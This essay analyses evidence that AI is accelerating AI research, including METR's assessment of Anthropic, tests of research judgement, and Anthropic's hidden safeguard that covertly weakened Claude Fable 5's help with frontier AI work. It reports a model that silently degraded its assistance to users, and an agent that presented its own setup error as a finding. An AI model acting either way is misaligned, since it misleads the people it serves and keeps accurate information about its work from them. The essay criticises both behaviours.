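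A better test would compare growth in code with growth in finished work. Suppose a laboratory wrote four times as much code as before but completed only 1.4 times as many research projects. Its finished work would have grown as the fourth root of its code, whereas Kwa's model gives the square root at e = 1. If the fourth root held, eight times as much code would bring an uplift of only 1.7.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

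A more direct measure of acceleration is how fast a company's models are improving. METR measured this with unusual access to Anthropic's records in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks on the work. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models.

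METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can see only part of the evidence, a graph of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

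That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

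When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for its models alone would be more reliable. The difference matters because faster coding could explain a factor of 1.4 much more easily than one of 1.9.

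A single large jump can also look like a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models could be consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models in METR's graph make that explanation much less plausible. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted new lines to the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well.

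The acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. One person at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. The company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. That check might have shown whether capabilities researchers had got more chips for their experiments.

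Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. The redacted evidence probably supports the same conclusion as the graph, since METR controlled its own conclusions and had little reason to exaggerate. Before the assessment, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

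According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that a day or two of programming per idea used to put people off some experiments, and that with AI's help they now test many more. The researchers didn't need to become better at choosing experiments, because they could test more of them and choose less carefully. The strict bottleneck rules out this kind of substitution. However, experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for chips, and they can all fail.

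### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra starts from a doubled pace of progress and works backwards to what it implies about researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms and data (together, "software") get more out of it. Researchers' work directly affects only software. Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold in total. Doubling that pace would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold. If training compute still grows threefold, software has to contribute the remaining 27-fold, which is three years of its old progress in one. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to speed up by a factor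 of about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Software progress depends on both researchers and experiment compute. Cotra assumes they matter about equally, so software progress speeds up by the square root of researcher uplift. Making it two to three times faster would then require a four- to ninefold researcher uplift.

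Cotra's last step is to argue that the uplift must grow over time. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. AI companies used to compensate by hiring steadily and buying more chips. At twice the pace, Anthropic uses up the easy improvements faster but can't hire much faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep up that pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about 10 after several months.

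Kwa and Cotra both use an uplift of 10 to mean that researchers do everything as if they were working ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar reading of an earlier claim from Anthropic, whose staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March. It takes the claim to mean that the uplift is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour.

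Cotra cites informal polls at Anthropic as support. Staff said, through emoji reactions in a chat program, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and it is even weaker as a check on Cotra's arithmetic, because people can be many times faster at the tasks they now hand to AI without getting many times as much research done. The staff's estimates may also be wrong, since the developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

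### Why Cotra's figure is higher than Kwa's

Kwa's overall speed-up of 1.77 is close to METR's 1.9, but the two figures measure different things. Kwa's is the speed-up in research, which produces better software, while METR's is the speed-up in the growth of models' capabilities, which also depend on training compute. If training compute and software used to contribute equally to that growth, making software progress 1.77 times as fast would make capabilities grow only about 1.4 times as fast. Coding by itself would then explain less than half of the acceleration in METR's main estimate, even on Kwa's fairly generous assumptions.

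Cotra's method works backwards from a measured result, so small changes in that result make a large difference. The following figures use Cotra's equal weighting of researchers and experiment compute, and leave out the last step about improvements getting harder to find:

| Growth in capabilities, compared with the old pace | Uplift needed if compute and software used to contribute equally | Uplift needed if software used to contribute twice as much |
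|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR, with models from all developers) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.63 (dprkay, after a one-time jump) | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 1.72 (METR's 1.9, counting only the 80% due to AI) | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 (Cotra's starting point) | 9.0 | 6.3 |

If the true figure is 1.4, there is little gap to explain, because Kwa's 2.83 lies between the two uplifts that a figure of 1.4 requires. If the pace doubled, AI must be helping researchers with much more than code.

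Timing could narrow the gap a little. Kwa used code output from the second quarter of 2026, and output was probably higher by October. If it kept growing as fast as it did between the first two quarters, it would have reached about 15 times the old level by the end of the year, giving an uplift of 3.9. But METR's figure is an average over the year from October 2025, and code output was only about 2.5 times the old level in the first months of that year. So later data would raise Kwa's number but wouldn't explain why progress was already so fast in the spring.

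Good programmers can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Claude already beats skilled people at speeding up training code in Anthropic's small test, and any similar speedup in real training code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the computing power needed for each experiment would speed up research by a further 37%. Kwa's calculation omits this gain because it covers only researchers' time, and Cotra wrongly attributes the gain to researchers working faster. Because the gain comes from coding skill, it strengthens the acceleration claim, even though it shrinks the uplift that Cotra needs.

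The rest of the gap would have to come from help with work other than coding, and Kwa deliberately assumed there was no such help. At e = 1, with half of researchers' time spent coding, the uplift is the square root of the product of the growth in code and the growth in other work. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. With eight times as much code, an uplift of 6 would require 4.5 times as much other work, and an uplift of 10 would require 12.5 times as much.

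A factor of 12.5 is very hard to believe. Anthropic reported in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. METR found in the autumn that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". A factor of two or three is much more plausible, because a lot of researchers' other work, such as reading logs, summarising papers, writing up results and watching training runs, takes little judgement. OpenAI's agents can already do these tasks most of the time. If METR's main estimate is right, an uplift of roughly four to six therefore fits the evidence better than 10.

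If a government permitted AI coding assistants and managed to remove all other AI help, researchers would still get 2.83 times as much done as without AI on Kwa's figures, or about 1.6 times as much on Rush's. Even a tenfold uplift would be the product of that 2.83 from coding and about 3.5 from other help.

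## What research needs beyond coding and mathematics

The main reply to the objection is that AI research also takes judgement, which skill at coding and mathematics doesn't provide. If judgement is a separate ability, a government could prohibit AI that has it and still allow coding assistants. The assistants would still make researchers faster, as the uplift estimates show, but couldn't replace them.

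Research judgement, which many researchers call taste, is skill at choosing questions and experiments and at interpreting unclear results. Recent tests of it seem to conflict, with models doing clearly worse than people in some and beating experts in others.

### METR's tests of coding and of judgement

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as the logarithm of the human time rises, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

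Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these figures for METR on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

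The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some people fail and few people try each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for this uncertainty and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon might be 12 hours or 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent doublings were all above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder.

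METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and the results were much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At designing evaluations, models have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5, though the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR.

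Failing to design evaluations is a weakness in an automated researcher because, as Cindy Wu objected to Patel, nobody can improve a score on an evaluation that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show roughly how far AI lags on less tidy work. In October, its agents' estimated success rate was slightly below half on tasks of two to four hours. This suggests they succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. At METR's doubling time, the gap is roughly a year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's success rates are estimates and its tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides how easy they are to check. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap means.

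### Where models fall short

The most thorough test of whole research projects is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The papers' original authors graded the results.

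The authors gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, so the engineering was not the problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agent to get stuck in errors.

The agent's first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' early ideas. But it dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the personas project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed course in the remaining 110. Instead, it argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which one of the authors called a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts. A second AI system reviewed the agent's drafts over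 about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain the result, because the faults are specific and the team published its reviews. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures.

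Epoch AI had similar results when it tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

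*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from the October round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could return no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Raising the limit would have taken only trivial programming, but the model first had to check whether its own setup was causing the failures.

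Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found the same on a much larger scale. It gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers went on to pursue than at finding concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them thought the AI proposals' main weakness was their chance of success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the agents were apparently not finding good ideas that people had missed.

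Models also have trouble recognising good proposals. For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had researchers talk through their disagreements and kept only strongly held preferences, which should have left the clearer cases. Even so, the best model, Claude Fable 5, closed little more than a third of the gap between chance and the estimated performance of human experts. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports a similar impression from ordinary use, that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misses what the user wanted.

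Expert preference is an imperfect standard, though, and a model that disagrees with experts about a proposal may occasionally be right. In the online discussion of the work by Baig and colleagues, a commenter doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also cites research in which judgements of ideas often reversed once someone had carried out the ideas.

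### Where models beat experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged models by what their experiments achieved and kept coding out of the comparison. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models and protecting models against hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best expert attempt at each as the standard.

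One measure of research judgement is how much experiment compute it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours of compute to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 a run against $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the compute they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

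The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the submissions that models chose as their final answers, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a part. The lack of new components is therefore weak evidence that models lack something human researchers have. Forty hours of computing on a fixed problem may not require invention.

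Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report another success for AI. They had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

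For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The winning methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

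The comparison favors the agents because they tested roughly 150 methods and kept the best, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. Even experts' ideas often don't work on the first try. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

### What distinguishes the tasks

The difference between the two groups of results has little to do with how clever the ideas are. It depends mostly on whether the model gets a reliable score while it works:

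| Test | Automatic score available to the model | Who or what decided the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Yes | Hidden test data | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| Chen and colleagues' alignment tasks | Yes | Benchmarks | The agents beat the best human idea on seven of seven failures |
| Open-ended research papers | No, only written reviews | The original authors | Two rejections |
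| METR's evaluation design | No | METR's staff | No useful designs |
| TASTE | No | Experts' preferences | 60% agreement, against an estimated 77% for people |

On TasteVal, where Claude Opus 4.8 received a score for each experiment it chose, its multiplier was 0.84, only slightly below the best experts. The same model did poor research for the two rejected papers, where it had no score and had to judge for itself whether it was making progress.

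Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scores on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had worked with visible scores and might have lost as much without them. The models kept about half of their efficiency, mostly by building their own tests of progress, so they retained some judgement without a score.

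The tests that models won also gave them the problem to work on. TasteVal measures the design and interpretation of experiments but not the choice of what to study, and people picked the ten alignment failures and the benchmarks for them. Feedback was also quick. Scoring on TasteVal usually takes less than 10 minutes, while it may take months to find out whether a research programme's question was a good one.

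### Trying many ideas instead of choosing well

A researcher with poor judgement can make up for it by testing more ideas. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve, and an agent with no judgement tests ideas at random and keeps the best. On average, the best of 10 ideas is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

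Now suppose that a researcher lists 100 ideas but tests only the most promising one. If the researcher's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' real value, the chosen idea will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one. The agent with no judgement can match that by testing 6 ideas. If the correlation is 0.8, the agent has to test 28. More experiments can therefore make up for a lack of judgement, and coding agents make each experiment much less work to set up.

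In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people supplied about four ideas for each failure. Even if the agents' ideas had been no better on average, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of 4 by about 1.6 standard deviations. The agents also learned from earlier attempts, which random testing does not allow for. So the experiment shows that agents can find good methods when they can run many trials, but not that they choose ideas as well as experts do. That difference may not matter to a company that only wants the method.

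Noise is one limit on the substitution. If random variation in the scores is as large as the real differences between ideas, the top scorer among 150 will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical idea, compared with 2.65 without noise, and will look twice as good as it is. Agents that rarely repeat an experiment are especially prone to this error.

The compute needed for experiments is a more serious limit. At 30 minutes each, 150 trials take 75 hours on one chip, which costs less than $200 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100. If an idea can be tested only in a day-long run on 1,000 chips, one trial costs $60,000 and 150 trials cost $9 million. Faster coding doesn't lower that cost unless the better code also makes the run cheaper. Small trials can replace large ones when their results carry over to bigger models, as they did for Chen and colleagues. However,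 the agents' method for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly to production at Anthropic.

Models can also save experiments by thinking longer about each one. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, and it began to write numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though the confidence interval includes no improvement. Predicting results well enough to skip the experiment is harder. On 1,173 experiments, the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

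Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks limits of this sort will prevent a runaway acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which Lambert wrote soon after Karpathy released AutoResearch, accepts that models are becoming central to AI development. But Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, for three reasons:

- Agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, most of the difficulty lies in the last few percent of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model elsewhere.
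- Extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four, some people can use 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
- People decide who gets the computing power, and a company is unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to agents.

The bell-curve example supports Lambert on diminishing returns, since going from 100 trials to 1,000 gains only about 0.7 standard deviations. The claim about single numbers has held up less well. Chen and colleagues set 12 agents to work for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures at the same time. In another trial, an agent used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on those failures. During the main experiment,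 the agents' ideas became slightly less varied while their scores kept rising, so repetition was not yet holding them back. But people had chosen every score, and a developer has to balance far more than ten things in a leading model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic also counts somewhat against Lambert. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR cautions, however, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lambert expected a big step in 2026, so one fast year does not refute the forecast, though several more at a rising pace would.

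### A lasting difference or a delay

Some evidence suggests that research takes a different kind of ability from coding and mathematics. Newer models code much better than their predecessors but have shown no improvement on TASTE. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where work can be checked. Progress on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML had not accelerated, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure. If training improves only what a computer can score, models' judgement about other work could lag indefinitely.

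But most of the evidence fits a delay better. On TasteVal, the multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5. The same agent did the coding throughout, so the improvement was in judgement. In a year, models went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to slightly above it. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, which is a large gain if the two rounds are comparable.

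Developers may also be able to train judgement directly. *The Tasteful Agent* studies points in long tasks where an agent has to choose between two directions and the recorded outcome shows which was better, which gives a question of judgement a correct answer. The paper reports that training can transfer taste from one model to another, and that better judgement makes agents succeed more often. This won't work as well for choosing a research programme, where the outcome may take years and nobody records what the alternative would have achieved.

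The gap is therefore probably temporary, and it has already closed for designing experiments when a clear score measures the results. For choosing problems and knowing when an answer is good enough, it could last one year or many, and there is too little evidence to say which.

If the gap were permanent, the reply would be right to separate the two abilities, but the prohibition would prevent little, because better coding would never produce an AI system that could run a research programme by itself. The remaining danger would be faster research, with people supplying the judgement and agents testing thousands of ideas, and a ban on AI researchers would not prevent that.

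If the gap is a delay, whether the objection holds depends on how judgement improves. Judgement may need its own training, on records of past research or on machine learning experiments. A government could then restrict that training while letting coding improve, and the objection would be wrong about this part of research. But judgement may improve as a by-product of making models more capable in general. Jaffe and Sherburn think this may be what has happened so far, since developers may not yet be training for it directly. In that case, a developer could follow a rule that permitted only better coding assistants and still end up with a better researcher.

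## Claude Fable 5 as an attempt to allow coding and block AI development

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the leading public model on most coding benchmarks, but limited the model's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. No government appears to have tried a similar policy of allowing better coding assistants while holding back AI research.

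Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that Fable 5, the public version, lost very little general coding ability. It scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, compared with 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous best public model. Anthropic had therefore trained one very capable model and was trying to control what people used it for, rather than training a model to be good at coding and bad at AI development.

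### How the safeguard worked

Anthropic gave three examples of the work it wanted to detect: building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. All three are mostly engineering. Anthropic treated some kinds of programming as AI development, as in the composition claim, and tried to separate them from other programming by their purpose.

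Users could not see the first version of the safeguard. Fable 5 still answered a flagged request, but Anthropic made the help less effective. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes the original passage of the system card, which lists three possible methods: altering the user's request, steering the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small number of specially trained parameters. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which suggests that it was hard to weaken one ability without disturbing others, though the released version apparently avoided the problem.

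The original card estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card, which describes a different version of the safeguard, gives no estimate. A figure of 0.05% also circulates, but neither passage contains it.

If those few organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models tend to use them heavily.

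Anthropic's main stated reason was that Claude could speed up other developers whose systems were just as risky but less well protected, though it admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that an automatic safeguard would also stop developers who were willing to break the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said after the release that it also did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs on them.

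The same system card concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. If the acceleration claim is true, it makes sense to restrict the use of a model for AI development even when the model can't do a researcher's job.

### The objections and the reversal

Anthropic's launch post described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests in these areas went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The post did not mention the safeguard on AI development, which readers found on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Within hours, many AI researchers were angry.

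*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

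In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Anthropic had the right to restrict its model and that its visible safeguards were at least consistent. But he asks why there was no visible safeguard for AI research, and concludes that the hidden one looked like a way to protect Anthropic's lead. This suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss, because blocking rival developers serves both Anthropic's stated safety concerns and its commercial interest.

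*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of its author's friends in AI safety research could tell whether the safeguard covered their work, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. Some of them train models to be safer or study how models work internally, which can require much of the same code as frontier development. The first version of the safeguard therefore probably hindered more research than the 0.03% figure suggests, because it also deterred people whose requests it would never have flagged.

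Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to get right, and that a hidden one could be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

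Under the new version, a separate AI system called a classifier flags requests that involve frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. When a flagged request comes from a developer's own software, Anthropic refuses it and gives a reason, unless the developer has chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

The change reduced the classifier's precision, the share of flagged requests that really are about frontier development. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, or harmless requests flagged by mistake. According to the revised card, the company had put coverage and robustness first and would improve precision later. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the model's safeguards in general as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

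The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He argued that the company with the best model could still use it for frontier research while everyone else got less help, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's advantage would grow. He proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else had full access. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition.

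That conclusion is too strong, because the leading laboratory's researchers could keep working without their best model. Suppose a laboratory makes one unit of progress a year without its best model and 1.5 with it. A rival that starts one unit behind would catch up in two years. Once it took the lead, it would have to stop using its own best model too. Whichever laboratory led would advance one unit a year, so the frontier would keep moving, but a third more slowly than if every laboratory had the help.

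The rule would also be hard to apply. A rival might use the best model to prepare one very large improvement and jump far ahead before anyone ranked the result. A leading laboratory might keep its strongest model unreleased, so it would never be ranked and nobody else could use it. Outsiders would struggle to check what the leader's staff did with it. The proposal would also give the strongest assistance to the developers Anthropic was worried about, including those with the weakest safeguards.

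Howard's criticism is stronger than the proposal. The safeguard is poorly suited to slowing AI development as a whole because it leaves out Anthropic itself, where METR later estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. It fits the narrower aim of not speeding up developers that Anthropic considers less careful than itself. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether Anthropic is more careful, and its rivals have no reason to take its word for that.

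### What the safeguard controlled

A classifier that sends some requests elsewhere does not change the model's abilities. Fable 5 could still do whatever frontier development work Mythos 5 could do, but Anthropic decided which requests reached it. Such a safeguard is much easier to change than a model's training, as the reversal in under two days showed. It also depends entirely on the company running the model, which can widen, narrow or remove it at any time.

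Users whose requests the classifier flagged could still get a lot of help from Opus 4.8. It is weaker than Fable 5 at difficult programming, scoring 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark based on changes to real software projects, while Fable 5 scored 29.3%. But Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best human experts on TasteVal. Sending AI developers to Opus 4.8 denied them Anthropic's latest improvements but still gave them an AI system that can help with research.

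The safeguard also seems to have let Fable 5 itself handle a good deal of AI research. The system card reports that Fable 5 came first on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes designing new optimizers. Fable 5 also did best in Prime Intellect's August experiment with a small language model. It would probably not have done so well if the classifier had sent most of the requests in these tests to Opus 4.8.

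Allowing small-scale experiments fits Anthropic's wording, since a tiny language model is far from the frontier. But it leaves a gap because methods that researchers find on small models can also work on large ones, as the Muon optimizer did. A safeguard that detects work on large training systems could block the engineering needed to use a new method at scale but still let the model help someone discover it.

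The opposite problem is that ordinary software increasingly resembles AI research. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes how the developer of a small travel app trained its reranker, a model that puts search results in a better order. The developer was also adapting CLIP, a model that links images and text, and noted that such models had been frontier research five years earlier. Much of the code for preparing data and running training is similar whether the result is a travel app or a rival to Claude. A classifier therefore has to infer scale and purpose from what the user happens to mention, and Anthropic has to keep updating its idea of what counts as frontier research.

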